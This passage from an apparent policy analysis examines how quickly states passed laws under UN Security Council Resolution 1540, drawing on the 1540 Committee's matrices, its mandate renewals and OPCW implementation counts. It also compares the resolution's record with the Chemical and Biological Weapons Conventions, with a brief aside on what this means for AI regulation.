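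On this view, vagueness is partly a problem of the early years. The Stimson Center concedes that many people have questioned the words "appropriate" and "effective", since countries differ on what is appropriate, but says that sharing model laws and effective practices has led to a shared understanding of the terms. The Council could not have agreed on detailed definitions in seven months, and practitioners would rather have had a vague duty in 2004 and clarified it over time than have waited for a precise one.

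Practitioners can also argue that slow implementation is a reason to start early. Suppose a state needs ten years to pass its laws once it has a duty to do so. Resolution 1540 bound it in April 2004, so it finishes in 2014. A treaty proposed in September 2003 that took nine years to bind anyone, as the Nuclear Terrorism Convention did, would have bound the state in 2012 at the earliest, and it would finish in 2022. The state therefore finishes more than eight years earlier under the resolution. The treaty would produce national laws sooner only if lawmaking took over eight years longer under the resolution than under the treaty.

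The exception is a government that legislates before the treaty binds it. It would be ready in 2012, two years earlier than if it took ten years to comply with the resolution. But a government that diligent would probably not take ten years after a Council vote. States that never join the treaty have no treaty date to compare. The calculation favours the practitioners unless exclusion causes very long delays, so the untested claim about exclusion is very important to the critics' case.

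In 2004 the Council did not plan for the Committee to last decades. Spain's delegate considered two years satisfactory, and Germany's delegate hoped that by then "the Committee and the resolution will have fulfilled their task". The Council has since extended the Committee's mandate repeatedly.

| Resolution | Adopted | Committee's mandate ends | Length of new mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1540 | April 2004 | April 2006 | up to 2 years |
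| 1673 | April 2006 | April 2008 | 2 years |
| 1810 | April 2008 | April 2011 | 3 years |
| 1977 | April 2011 | April 2021 | 10 years |
| 2325 | December 2016 | no change | none |
| 2663 | November 2022 | November 2032 | 10 years |

Two short extensions covered the gap between April 2021 and November 2022.

Official expectations of how long the work would take changed early. In April 2006 the Committee reported to the UN Security Council that national lawmaking was "an ongoing process that may not always have immediate results", and asked for two more years. The Council agreed. In *Resolution 1673 (2006)*, it told the Committee to intensify its efforts and asked states with overdue first reports to send them "without delay", but it set no similar pace for overdue laws. *UN Extends Committee on Terrorists and Arms*, a news report from the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, describes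 general satisfaction with the Committee and an acknowledgement that much work remained.

In 2004 Germany had hoped that implementation would be finished in two years, but in 2008 members were still arguing about how much longer the Committee should have. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and other Western countries wanted five years, some states wanted only two, and they settled on three. In Resolution 1810 the Council also encouraged states to plan how they would carry out their duties, and it called implementation "a long-term task that will require continuous efforts".

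Resolution 1977 gave the Committee a ten-year mandate and gave formal status to its Group of Experts, the small staff that gathers information and advises states. It also asked the Committee to consider preparing an optional technical guide for states. Even the Committee, which is in charge of implementation, took more than fourteen years to approve a guide on export controls, one part of paragraph 3. It did so in about September 2025, after the Council had asked again in Resolution 2663.

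Resolution 2325 followed a comprehensive review, the Committee's periodic study of how far all states have carried out Resolution 1540. Resolution 2325 stressed contact with parliaments because they enact the laws. During the review, in August 2016, Pakistan's Permanent Mission to the UN insisted that expert visits and national action plans remain voluntary, and warned that "naming and shaming" states with little capacity could damage cooperation. The plans are still voluntary. Support for keeping the Committee has probably depended on its having little power to press states. This helps explain both why it has lasted and why it cannot hurry a reluctant government.

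The Council adopted Resolution 2663 nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the permanent members could agree on few other security questions. Any of them could have ended the Committee by vetoing its renewal. The mandate now ends 28 years after the original vote. In November 2025 the Committee's chair told the Council that states had made significant progress, but that full implementation "remains a long-term task".

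Practitioners can fairly cite the extensions of the committee's mandate as evidence that a quick vote created something durable, while critics can read them as a series of missed targets. The extensions alone do not show whether the process produced laws, because a committee can keep its mandate for decades while parliaments do nothing. Olberg offers a little evidence that it did. Some states that had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1994 and 1997 were only then reporting that they had recently carried out parts of it, and he thought Resolution 1540 had clearly given them an incentive. But the convention's organisation was already working to get national laws passed, so the resolution cannot be given all the credit.

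### The questions that divide the three views

Supporters of the Council route, critics and practitioners agree on when the duty began but disagree about what followed, starting with how long states took to pass the laws. If most states had the main prohibitions and controls within three or four years, the fast vote led to protection quickly, and the lack of a deadline did little harm. If many states still lacked them after fifteen years, the seven months of drafting were a small part of the total time, and supporters have been measuring the wrong period.

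The dates of the laws do not show whether the resolution caused them. Some governments would have legislated anyway, to carry out a treaty or in response to the September 11 attacks, and in those countries the head start that practitioners value is worth nothing. It matters most where governments drafted bills only because of the Council's demand.

The reasons some states were slow also matter. A shortage of legal drafters or customs officers would delay laws required by a treaty about as much as those required by the Council, so the Council route would still be faster. But resentment at a rule written by others, or confusion over terms that treaty negotiators might have defined, would be a drawback of the Council route itself.

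Whether any of these answers apply to AI depends partly on how quickly the regulated technology changes. A law on nerve agents passed ten years late still covers most of the dangerous chemicals, but an AI law passed that late may regulate systems that nobody uses any more.

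## What states had done by 2006, 2011, 2016, 2022 and 2026

Four years after the Council adopted Resolution 1540, the 1540 Committee's matrices recorded a law against the private production of chemical or nuclear weapons for about half of UN members, and one for biological weapons for slightly fewer. After eighteen years, the matrices recorded about three quarters of the prohibitions in paragraph 2, but only half of the border and export controls and two fifths of the measures for keeping materials secure. The Committee does not treat a matrix as a judgment of whether a state complies, and the totals sometimes rose because its experts found laws that already existed.

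### How the matrix works

The Group of Experts draws up a matrix for every UN member, and the Committee approves it. Each field covers one element of the resolution, such as a law against making biological weapons or a penalty for breaking it. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the experts work mainly from national reports and add official government information, including what governments have given to other international bodies. They send the draft to the state, which can comment or supply more material. The Committee approves the matrix for publication after agreeing the contents with the state, and publishes it only with the state's consent.

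An X means the Committee thinks the state has taken a relevant step, or the state has cited a law or an official practice as evidence of one. A question mark means the cited law may be incomplete or irrelevant. "NA" (not applicable) means the state has specified through a binding instrument that it does not possess the relevant materials or facilities. The experts leave a field blank when they have too little information to enter an X or a question mark, so the state may still have a law.

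The Committee writes that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance", and that an X does not show that a state has fully met the obligation. It uses them to direct assistance and to guide its exchanges with governments. The disclaimer is probably partly diplomatic, since governments might supply less information to a body that graded them. The Committee has still added up the entries, and its *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) describes recorded measures as "an important means for measuring progress". That seems a fair use of them, as long as nobody reads a total as the share of the resolution that states have carried out.

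The totals also give some duties more weight than others. The 2016 report covers 332 fields for each of 193 states, or 64,076 possible entries. Dividing its subtotals by the number of states gives 78 fields for the prohibitions in paragraph 2, 98 for accounting for and securing materials, and 156 for border and export controls. A state could outlaw and punish every private activity listed in paragraph 2 and still have fewer than a quarter of the possible measures.

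### First reports

Olberg counted 51 first reports submitted by the deadline of 28 October 2004, which means that just over a quarter of the UN's 191 members met it. The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) gives a total of 168 by April 2011, including 13 that had arrived since mid-2008.

| Date | States that had sent a first report | States that had not |
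|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | 51 | 140 |
| Mid-2008 | 155 | 37 |
| April 2011 | 168 | 24 |
| April 2016 | 176 | 17 |
| 2022 | 185 | 8 |
| March 2026 | 185 | 8 |

Thirteen of the 17 states that had not sent a first report by 2016 were in Africa. A first report from Mozambique later brought the number of reporting states to 185, according to the United Nations. In March 2023 the 1540 Committee told the Council that no state had sent a first report since its previous briefing. Three years later the number was still 185, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

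Nearly every state has reported, but a report can describe plans instead of laws, and many are old. By April 2016 states had sent 430 reports, including later additions, and 331 of those dated from 2004 to 2008. Sixty-three states had sent only a first report. The 1540 Committee acknowledged that its experts increasingly had to search for official information themselves. As a result, the matrices are more up to date than the reports, but an entry can depend on whether a government publishes its laws where the experts can find and read them.

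### Laws on record by 2011

In 2006 the Committee found legislation against the spread of these weapons in 65 states, about a third of UN members. By 2011 it had found it in at least 140, or nearly three quarters. The table gives figures by weapon type from the 2011 and 2016 reports. Each cell shows the number of states in 2008, 2011 and 2016, in that order.

| Measure on record | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
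|---|---|---|---|
| Law against making the weapon | 97, 115, 146 | 105, 135, 161 | 86, 112, 129 |
| Penalty for making it | 76, 92, 117 | 96, 123, 142 | 83, 95, 105 |
| Law against financing prohibited activities | 66, 125, 158 | 71, 128, 166 | 64, 121, 161 |
| Law on securing materials in production | 62, 81, 97 | 60, 74, 69 | 53, 60, 53 |
| Law on physical protection of materials | 61, 74, 94 | 37, 53, 55 | 39, 46, 50 |
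| Border or customs controls | 114, 163, 178 | 118, 166, 179 | 120, 167, 176 |
| Export licensing | 76, 90, 114 | 77, 91, 112 | 71, 87, 83 |

The company in the laboratory example was making a toxin as a weapon, so the biological column applies to it. In 2008, four years after the vote, 86 of 192 states had a law on record against what it was doing. By 2016, 129 states had one, and the experts had found none in the other 64. Chemical prohibitions were more common throughout, probably because the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the required criminal legislation in more detail.

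The first row shows that about half of all states had the most basic prohibition within four years, which supporters of the Council route could cite as evidence of fairly quick results. The rows on materials support their case less well, since in 2008 only 37 states had a law on record for the physical protection of materials related to chemical weapons, and 39 had one for biological materials.

The average state had measures in 93 (about 30%) of the 313 fields that the 1540 Committee analysed for 2008, and in 128 (about 41%) by 2011. Over the same three years, the number of states with measures in 30 fields or fewer fell from 63 to 21.

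Controls on knowledge were less common than controls on goods. In 2011, 66 states controlled intangible transfers of technology, such as emailing a weapons design, up from 46 in 2008. Only 47 had rules on passing sensitive information to foreign nationals inside the country, up from 18. The Committee explained that export controls traditionally apply to physical items crossing borders, and that the growing accessibility of technology posed a significant challenge to them.

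### Slower growth to 2016 and 2022

The average state had 159 of 332 possible measures in 2016. For comparison, the Committee recalculated the 2011 average on an almost identical set of fields and got 134 of 330. It described the change as an "absolute overall increase of approximately 7 per cent", meaning percentage points, since the share rose from about 41% to 48%. The number of measures per state grew by nearly a fifth.

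Measures implementing the prohibitions in paragraph 2 rose fastest, by 15 points. Measures for securing materials and for controlling trade each rose by 5 points. The Committee was concerned that security measures for chemical materials had remained "virtually static", with 138 states still having no regulations on record for physically protecting them. Some of the counts for biological materials fell.

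The regions also differed widely from the global average. In 2016 the Western group, which includes countries such as Canada and Australia as well as western Europe, had 85% of possible measures in place, compared with 80% in eastern Europe, 41% in the Asia-Pacific group, 39% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 28% in Africa. For border and export controls, the figures ranged from 90% in the Western group to 18% in Africa. Twelve years after every UN member became obliged to legislate, a broker could still have found many countries with weak rules.

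The 2022 comprehensive review reported a further rise of about 6% in recorded measures. The table compares its levels with those of 2016. For paragraph 1, the 2016 figure is the share of states (139 of 193) that had explicitly committed not to support non-state actors seeking these weapons.

| Share of possible measures on record | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: no support for non-state actors | 72% | 79% |
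| Paragraph 2: prohibitions | 66% | 77% |
| Paragraph 3(a) and (b): securing materials | 42% | 40% |
| Paragraph 3(c) and (d): border and export controls | 43% | 51% |
| Nuclear | 51% | 61% |
| Chemical | 50% | 58% |
| Biological | 42% | 50% |

The percentage for paragraph 1 is the share of states that have promised in writing not to support weapons-makers. A state can withhold that support without a written promise, so the other 21% are not necessarily in breach.

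The pairs of figures are not strictly comparable, because in 2017 the Committee adopted a new matrix template with fewer fields. The levels for each weapon type rose by 8 to 10 points, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rise of 6% unless the new template accounts for some of the difference. The template may also explain the fall from 42% to 40% in measures for securing materials, since it is unlikely that many states repealed their laws.

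### How long to finish at this pace

If the 6% in the 2022 review means percentage points, recorded measures grew by about one point a year between 2016 and 2022. At that pace, measures for securing materials, which stood at 40% in 2022, would reach 100% in 2082, 78 years after the Council voted on a resolution that took seven months to draft. Border and export controls would reach 100% in 2071, and the prohibitions in 2045.

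These dates are only an illustration. If the 6% increase is relative, it is about three points on a base of 48%, or half a point a year, and the 60 years become roughly 120. The Committee probably meant percentage points, partly because it had meant points in 2016. As a rough check, weighting the 2022 levels for paragraphs 2 and 3 by the number of fields each had in 2016 gives an overall level of about 54%, six points higher than in 2016.

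The pace for all measures together may also be wrong for measures to secure materials. These gained about a point a year from 2011 to 2016, but the published level then fell, and extending that decline would never bring it to 100%. States also move at different speeds. Between 2011 and 2016, those that started with few measures gained about 12 points on average, while those that started with many gained about 4. The states furthest behind may therefore catch up faster than a straight line suggests, although the measures they leave until last may be the hardest.

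A larger problem is that 100% is the wrong target, because the 2016 total counts every field for every state, including fields on nuclear materials for countries that have none. The 1540 Committee noted that one UN regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four, and that groups with less nuclear energy had fewer measures for securing nuclear materials. A country without a reactor does not urgently need detailed rules on storing reactor fuel. If a typical state needed only 70% of the measures in this category, the remaining 30 points would take until 2052 at the same pace.

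The same allowance is harder to make for border controls because, as the Committee pointed out, traffickers can route a shipment through any country, including one that makes nothing they want. The Committee still thought its reviews might take some account of how much sensitive material a state can manufacture and export.

### New laws or better searching

According to the 1540 Committee's 2011 report, 63 states had reported at least one measure to penalise non-state actors for the prohibited activities by 2008, and the Committee's data showed such measures in 166 states by 2011. Taken at face value, these figures mean that 103 states created their first penalty in about three years, compared with 63 in the previous four.

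The two numbers are not comparable. Elsewhere in the same report, the Committee counts 96 states that already had a penalty for making chemical weapons in 2008. The 2008 figure for states with at least one penalty should therefore have been at least 96, and the increase at most 70. This correction alone removes about a third of the apparent increase. The figure of 63 may cover only states that had "reported" a penalty, whereas the later number comes from matrices that include laws the experts found themselves. It could also be a drafting error, because the same number appears six paragraphs earlier as the count of states with measures in 30 fields or fewer.

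Some of the remaining increase probably came from better searching for existing laws. In mid-2008, 37 states had not sent a first report. By 2011 the experts had drawn up matrices for all the states that still had not reported and sent them to the governments for review. A relevant article in one of these states' old criminal codes could then be counted for the first time, without any action by parliament.

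The increases in the financing and border figures also seem to include many laws that already existed. The number of states with a recorded law against financing nuclear weapons activities rose from 66 in 2008 to 125 in 2011. The Committee explained that in many cases states had used existing laws on terrorism and money laundering. Five years later, in a background paper for its open consultations, the 1540 Committee (2016) still described most of these entries as counter-terrorism measures that "could possibly cover weapons of mass destruction", and it found very few states with dedicated legislation. The number of states recorded as having border controls on nuclear items rose from 114 to 163 between 2008 and 2011. Almost every country has long had a customs law, so it is unlikely that 49 of them first acquired relevant powers in those three years.

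Some of the growth certainly came from new legislation. The 1540 Committee reported that some states had adopted new provisions to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that others had brought prohibitions from counter-terrorism treaties into their domestic law when they ratified those treaties. It said that some of the measures it added by 2016 came from laws that states had adopted after 2010 and others from older laws that the previous matrices had not included, but it did not say how many came from each.

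The average state's share of possible measures rose by about 11 percentage points in the three years to 2011, then by 7 in the next five years and about 6 in the six after that. This slowdown could reflect an early catch-up in finding laws that already existed, or a rush by the most willing governments followed by slower progress among the rest. Checking when each state passed the laws cited in the published matrices could settle the matter.

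Closer reading of national laws has also lowered some counts. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of states with a law on brokering (arranging deals in) materials related to nuclear weapons fell from 74 to 65. The number with penalties for breaking their accounting rules for biological materials fell from 63 to 47. The Committee attributed the decreases in the biological figures to a better understanding of the laws, which applied more narrowly than it had thought. A change in interpretation can therefore move a count by nine to sixteen states, as much as several years of lawmaking in the slower categories.

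Laws that the experts found late help the supporters' case on speed. A statute that first appeared in a matrix in 2011 may have been in force since 2003. If so, the early totals understate how many states were already covered, and the record overstates how long they took. But such a law is not evidence that the Council's vote achieved anything, because the state had it before the vote.

### What a recorded law says about enforcement

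The matrix has separate fields for legal frameworks and enforcement, but for the prohibitions in paragraph 2, "enforcement" mostly means that a law provides a penalty. These fields do not count investigations, prosecutions or convictions, so a state that has jailed a trafficker can have the same X as one whose police do not know the law exists.

Penalties are also less common than prohibitions. In 2016, 129 states had a law on record against making biological weapons, but only 105 had a penalty for doing so, up from 83 in 2008, an increase of fewer than three states a year. In the 88 states with no penalty on record, a prosecutor might have been unable to charge the toxin company, although some of those states may have had penalties that the experts did not find.

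Some entries do not require a national statute. In 2016, at least 178 states had a legal framework on record for accounting for nuclear materials, by far the highest figure among the measures for securing materials. Most of these entries are based on safeguards agreements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Only 106 to 108 states, depending on the activity, also had an enforcement measure.

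The two sets of fields are sometimes inconsistent. In 2011, 95 states were recorded as having a penalty for possessing nuclear weapons, but only 80 as having a legal framework prohibiting it. A law that punishes an act normally also prohibits it. The experts may have entered some articles of criminal codes only under enforcement, which would make the figure of 80 too low.

A state can also receive an X for a law with a serious gap. The Committee warned in 2011 that many states' criminal codes punish these activities only when the offender has a terrorist purpose, and it repeated the point about counter-terrorism laws in 2016. Such a law could fail to cover the toxin company and still be relevant enough for the state to receive an X.

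The record probably overstates how much states enforce their laws, and it may slightly understate how many laws some states have, since the experts leave a field blank when they cannot find enough information. These errors concern different things, so they do not cancel out.

### The update for the 2027 review

The totals from 2022 are still the latest. Resolution 2663 requires the Committee to conduct its next comprehensive review by December 2027, and in December 2025 the Committee adopted a paper on how to do so. The experts have begun updating the matrices, and the Committee invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026). By March 2026, 157 states had named an official as a point of contact for the resolution, which should make the draft matrices easier to check.

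For the 2016 review, the experts revised the matrices in 2014 and 2015, and the Committee published them in December 2015 and April 2016. It held open consultations in June 2016 and reported to the Council that December. On similar timing, the new matrices would appear between late 2026 and the spring of 2027. They could appear later, since the Committee planned the following review for 2021 but finished it in 2022, and three of its nine expert posts were vacant in March 2026.

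The review will probably criticize few governments publicly. The 2016 report had to be acceptable to every Council member, and Security Council Report's *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016) described its recommendations as "fairly general". The numbers may be more useful. If the Committee keeps the 2017 template, it will be able to compare two reviews on the same fields, which should show whether measures for securing materials really stalled after 2016.

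## Whether the resolution caused the laws, and whether a treaty would have done better

Judging the Council route requires knowing whether states would have passed the laws without the resolution, and whether another route would have produced them faster than the slow progress recorded in the matrices. Neither can be observed directly, so the closest available comparison is the record of the two older treaties that also oblige their members to legislate.

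### What governments could have done instead

By the practitioners' arithmetic, the Council was a better choice than a new treaty on private access to these weapons. Critics have a stronger alternative, which was for governments to make the parties to existing treaties meet their obligations. By mid-2004, 164 states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and 151 the Biological Weapons Convention, and both treaties already required national laws. This approach would have needed no time for adoption.

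Resolution 1540 imposed a new duty to prohibit private weapons-making on states outside the treaties. Comoros and Kiribati, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention only in 2025, according to NTI, about 21 years after the resolution bound them. But most UN members were already parties and had that duty by treaty, so the resolution gave them a second one. Whether the treaty critics preferred would have done better therefore depends on how quickly parties pass laws when only a treaty requires them to.

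### The Biological Weapons Convention since 1975

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention has required national measures since March 1975, but it sets no deadline, and the convention has no organisation to check the laws. *National Measures to Implement the Prohibitions in the BTWC* (Pearson and Sims, 2003) traces what the convention's review conferences, held roughly every five years, agreed about national laws. In 1980 the parties called on any state that had not yet taken the necessary measures to do so "immediately". They repeated the call in 1986 and 1991, and in 1991 they also agreed on an annual form with twelve yes-or-no questions about each state's laws and regulations. In March 2003, Pearson and Sims still thought that "all too few" parties had made any response known.

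The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation to assess national laws, so there has never been a yearly count of the parties that have them. The closest substitute is the 1540 Committee's matrices. In 2008, 33 years after the convention took effect, they showed that 86 states had a law against making biological weapons. The convention had at least 151 parties, so at least 65 of them had no such law on record. By 2022 states had 74% of the possible prohibitions and penalties for biological weapons, about 9% more than in 2016, according to two researchers at the UN's disarmament research institute writing in *20 Years of Resolution 1540* (2024), a journal issue from UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute.

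This is the best evidence that supporters of the Council have. After three decades of treaty duty and three separate calls for immediate action, a large share of the parties still had no basic prohibition. But the parties might have moved faster after 2004 even without the Council. Few governments worried about private groups making biological weapons for most of those decades, but by 2003 governments were worried. In November of that year, five months before the Council voted, the parties met specifically to discuss national laws and agreed on the value of reviewing and updating them. However, according to the United Nations, a working group of the parties was still developing measures on national implementation in 2024.

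### A treaty with an organisation and a deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder test for supporters because it has most of what the biological treaty lacks. Article VII requires parties to extend their penal laws to their own nationals abroad. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, review draft bills on request. In October 2003 the parties adopted an action plan that set November 2005 as the target date for all of them to have the necessary laws.

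The plan started badly. Spence (2005), in *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, reports that in early 2004, almost seven years after the convention took effect, 52 of 160 parties had laws covering the main areas needed to enforce it. Four months later the count was 53 of 164. Few parties had formally responded to the plan's requests or offered to help others.

The table gives the later counts. In 2013 the parties replaced the criteria for a complete law, so the figures before and after that year are not comparable. The newer criteria cover seven "initial measures", which include definitions, prohibitions, penalties and controls on listed chemicals.

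| Date | Parties | With some implementing law | With complete laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | 160 | not given | 52 (33%) |
| June 2004 | 164 | not given | 53 (32%) |
| July 2011 | 188 | not given | 88 (47%) |
| July 2012 | 188 | 115 | 88 (47%) |
| *New criteria from 2013* | | | |
| 2017 | 192 | 153 | 122 (64%) |
| 2018 | 193 | 155 | 122 (63%) |
| 2019 | 193 | 160 | 119 (62%) |
| 2020 | 193 | 158 | 119 (62%) |
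| 2022 | 193 | 158 | 122 (63%) |
| 2024 | 193 | 164 | 128 (66%) |
| July 2025 | 193 | 166 | 130 (67%) |

The figures for 2011 and 2012 come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2012). More than six years after the target date, 100 of the 188 parties had not reported complete laws. Seventy-three had no implementing measures. Of these, 13 had a bill before parliament, 41 had a draft waiting for government approval and 19 had not begun a draft.

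Morocco was the only party that completed its laws in the year to July 2012. It published the last missing statute in October 2011, fourteen and a half years after the convention became binding on it in April 1997. Iraq took a little over three years to pass a law, from February 2009 to May 2012, but had not yet covered every area. The number of parties with complete laws did not change that year, because Armenia dropped off the list after sending in new information about its laws.

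Governments completed their laws at about the same pace before and after June 2004. They could start drafting when the convention opened for signature in January 1993, and from then until June 2004 they completed four or five a year. From June 2004 to July 2011 they completed about five a year. Neither the action plan nor Resolution 1540 produced a visible jump. Either might still have helped, since the governments that had not acted by 2004 were presumably those that found it hardest.

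First reports to the OPCW came in bursts. Its regional charts show that a total of 83 parties had reported on their laws by 2002, 98 by 2003, 100 by 2004 and 112 by 2005. The largest increase, of 15 parties in 2003, came before the Council voted on Resolution 1540. The next largest, of 12 in 2005, came after the resolution but also in the treaty's own target year, so the charts cannot separate the effect of the resolution from that of the target date.

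The number of parties with complete laws has grown only slowly since the criteria changed. It rose from 118 in 2016 to 122 in 2017 (OPCW (2019)) and was no higher in 2018 (another OPCW (2019) report). It then slipped to 119 in the reports for 2019 and 2020 (OPCW (2019) and OPCW (2021)), before returning to 122 in OPCW (2022) and reaching 128 in OPCW (2024). Governments report on their own laws, and the secretariat attributes discrepancies such as the drop to 119 partly to their poor record-keeping.

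The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the latest count of parties with complete laws, 130. Twenty-seven parties had either passed no law or not reported one to the secretariat, and only nine of those answered its yearly request for information. From 2016 to 2025 the number with complete laws grew by 12. At that rate the other 63 parties would need about 47 more years, until 2072. This linear projection is no more reliable than the one for Resolution 1540, which puts the completion of border and export controls in 2071, but it gives little reason to think a treaty would have worked faster.

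The Chemical Weapons Convention had detailed duties, a permanent staff and a target date, and about half its parties had complete laws after fifteen years and two thirds after twenty-eight. It is therefore hard to argue that the same effort spent on treaties would have produced laws much faster. The comparison is imperfect because Resolution 1540 has bound the same governments since 2004, and a single statute can satisfy both. The 1540 matrices showed 161 states with a law against making chemical weapons in 2016, and the OPCW counted 153 parties with some implementing law in 2017. The two counts probably covered mostly the same laws.

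### Comparing the three kinds of weapon

Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so differences in national laws on the three probably have another cause, and the treaties are the obvious candidate. In 2011 more states had outlawed making chemical weapons than nuclear or biological ones. The lead of chemical over biological laws grew from 19 states in 2008 to 32 in 2016. During that period the OPCW was reviewing bills, while the Biological Weapons Convention had only a small support unit. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if a treaty organisation speeds up legislation.

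But the chemical treaty differs from the others in several ways. Besides its more detailed duty to legislate, it regulates an industry that many countries have, so ministries had practical reasons to pass a law. The nuclear figures also complicate the comparison. The IAEA is larger than the OPCW, yet laws against making nuclear weapons were barely more common than laws against making biological ones. Nuclear laws were far ahead on accounting for materials in production, which is the IAEA's own subject. In 2011, 164 states had a legal framework on record for nuclear materials, compared with 97 for chemical and 61 for biological materials. Organisations seem to get results mainly on the duties in their own treaties.

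The wording of the prohibitions allows a finer comparison. In 2011 the 1540 Committee recorded how many states had outlawed each activity. Most of these activities appear in both the resolution and the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but some appear only in the resolution and others only in the conventions.

| Activity | In paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 | In both conventions | States with a chemical law | States with a biological law |
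|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | yes | yes | 135 | 112 |
| Development | yes | yes | 129 | 98 |
| Transfer | yes | yes | 140 | 104 |
| Stockpiling | no | yes | 134 | 103 |
| Possession | yes | yes, as "retain" | 101 | 72 |
| Transport | yes | no | 50 | 52 |

Far more states had outlawed stockpiling than transport, although paragraph 2 mentions transport but not stockpiling. Similarly, in the nuclear column, 115 states had laws against manufacture and 112 against acquisition, both of which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids to most of its members. Only 45 had a law against development, which the treaty does not mention.

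The most natural explanation is that legislators copied the treaties. Some of the gap may come from how the experts filled in the matrix, since a ban on transferring or possessing a weapon will often also cover transporting it within the country. Still, transport laws are probably the better guide to what the resolution achieved by itself. The number of states with a law against transporting chemical weapons rose from 31 in 2008 to 50 in 2011, which was about a quarter of UN members seven years after the vote. Better searching for existing laws may account for part of that increase.

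### The rise in biological weapons laws

*Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023) is the closest study of the laws states passed after 2004. It assesses national penal laws on biological weapons and finds "a clear increase" over the previous eighteen years. De Vries writes that the increase "coincides with" Resolution 1540, a claim about timing that is much weaker than saying the resolution caused the laws. The study also finds that general laws against biological weapons and laws aimed at terrorism have diverged.

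In the UNICRI issue, De Vries returned to the terrorism laws, using a nearly complete collection of counter-terrorism legislation from the past twenty years. Most new laws on biological weapons crimes since 2004 are counter-terrorism laws. Some states included biological weapons in their definition of a terrorist act. Others created a separate offence, or counted biological agents as a kind of weapon or "lethal device". Many of the laws cover use but omit some earlier steps, such as manufacture or possession, that the resolution requires states to prohibit.

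The article cites legislation from 27 countries and gives dates for 24 of them. Nine of the dated texts are from 2004 to 2008, six from 2009 to 2013 and nine from 2014 to 2019. De Vries chose them to illustrate styles of drafting, so they are not a fair sample of when states acted. But laws from 2014 or later are hard to credit to a 2004 vote without some later pressure.

Kiribati shows how difficult attribution can be. It passed a counter-terrorism law in 2005, a year after the resolution and twenty years before it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so membership of that treaty cannot be the reason. The resolution may not be the reason either, because according to de Vries, laws of this type implement the Terrorist Bombings Convention, a 1997 treaty that supplied the phrase "lethal device". They forbid using such a device at public places and similar targets, so the company in the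 laboratory example could make its toxin in Kiribati without breaking that provision.

Nigeria's 2011 law is one of the more complete, since its definition of terrorism covers activities from research to use. Its list of these activities follows almost word for word a framework decision on terrorism that the European Union adopted in June 2002, nearly two years before Resolution 1540. De Vries puts Malta and Cyprus, both EU members, in the same group. In these cases the Council may have given governments a reason to legislate, but the text came from elsewhere. Resolution 1373 may have contributed as much to the counter-terrorism laws as Resolution 1540 did.

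People who worked on the resolution give it a larger role. Mihnea Motoc, the Romanian diplomat who first chaired the 1540 Committee, recalls in the same issue that it "took a lot of convincing" to overcome the reluctance of states that had to do things they had never done. If so, some of them would not have acted on their own initiative. The two disarmament researchers accept that governments' own fear of bioterrorism may explain part of the growth in biological measures, but think outreach by the Committee and other UN bodies was also important. Neither account separates the effect of that fear from the effect of the outreach, and Motoc is describing his own work.

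### Other reasons to legislate

Terrorist attacks were pushing governments towards such laws before 2004. Pearson and Sims (1998) argued in *National Implementation Measures* that the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo had underlined the importance of criminal laws on biological weapons. By 2003 they thought concern about bioterrorism had given governments "a greater sense of urgency". Attacks can also explain some of the late laws. The 2018 Indonesian amendments that de Vries cites passed parliament in the same month as a series of suicide bombings in Surabaya.

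Donors matter more for export controls. A US State Department office and an EU programme fund much of this work. A letter from the office and a technical director of the programme, published in UNICRI's *Domestic Controls* (2024), describes help with drafting laws in several countries. The EU programme has offered assistance to 53 countries. Moldova recently passed a trade control law with help from both donors, and Vietnam had reached the seventh in a series of workshops on drafting its own. Both donors use Resolution 1540 to justify the programmes, so their help is not a rival explanation for the laws. Without the resolution, they would probably still have wanted tighter export controls, but would have found it harder to present them as a duty rather than a favour to Washington or Brussels.

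A government may also want controls for the sake of its own trade. Moldova, a candidate for EU membership, needed its new law to meet EU requirements as well as the Council's. Malaysia told the OPCW that its 2010 law on exports and transit of dual-use goods took effect in July 2011. Resolution 1540 was at most one of several reasons for that law. The others included embarrassment over a Malaysian factory that had made parts for the Khan network, and a large electronics trade with countries that wanted assurances about where their technology ended up.

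Laws against financing these weapons multiplied suddenly between 2008 and 2011, and financial pressure is a likely cause. Many states told the 1540 Committee that they had acted through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, or through its regional counterparts. Participation is voluntary, but a poor assessment can make foreign banks wary of a country, which is a more immediate threat to a finance minister than anything the Committee can do.

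These causes vary by country. Donors and trading partners care most about countries that make or ship sensitive goods, and attacks prompt action mainly in the countries that suffer them. The resolution is most likely to have made the difference in small states that had no reason to act except the UN's request. Many of these states are among those with the fewest recorded measures, so the resolution probably had some effect there, but a modest one.

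### Using a resolution to strengthen treaties

A Council resolution can work alongside a treaty, as Resolution 1373 did with the Terrorist Financing Convention. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 1999, but only four states had ratified it when the Council passed Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001. The resolution imposed some of the convention's main duties on every state at once and called on all of them to join. The convention entered into force on 10 April 2002, 30 days after the required 22nd ratification, so at least 18 more states had ratified it in less than six months. Nearly every state is now a party.

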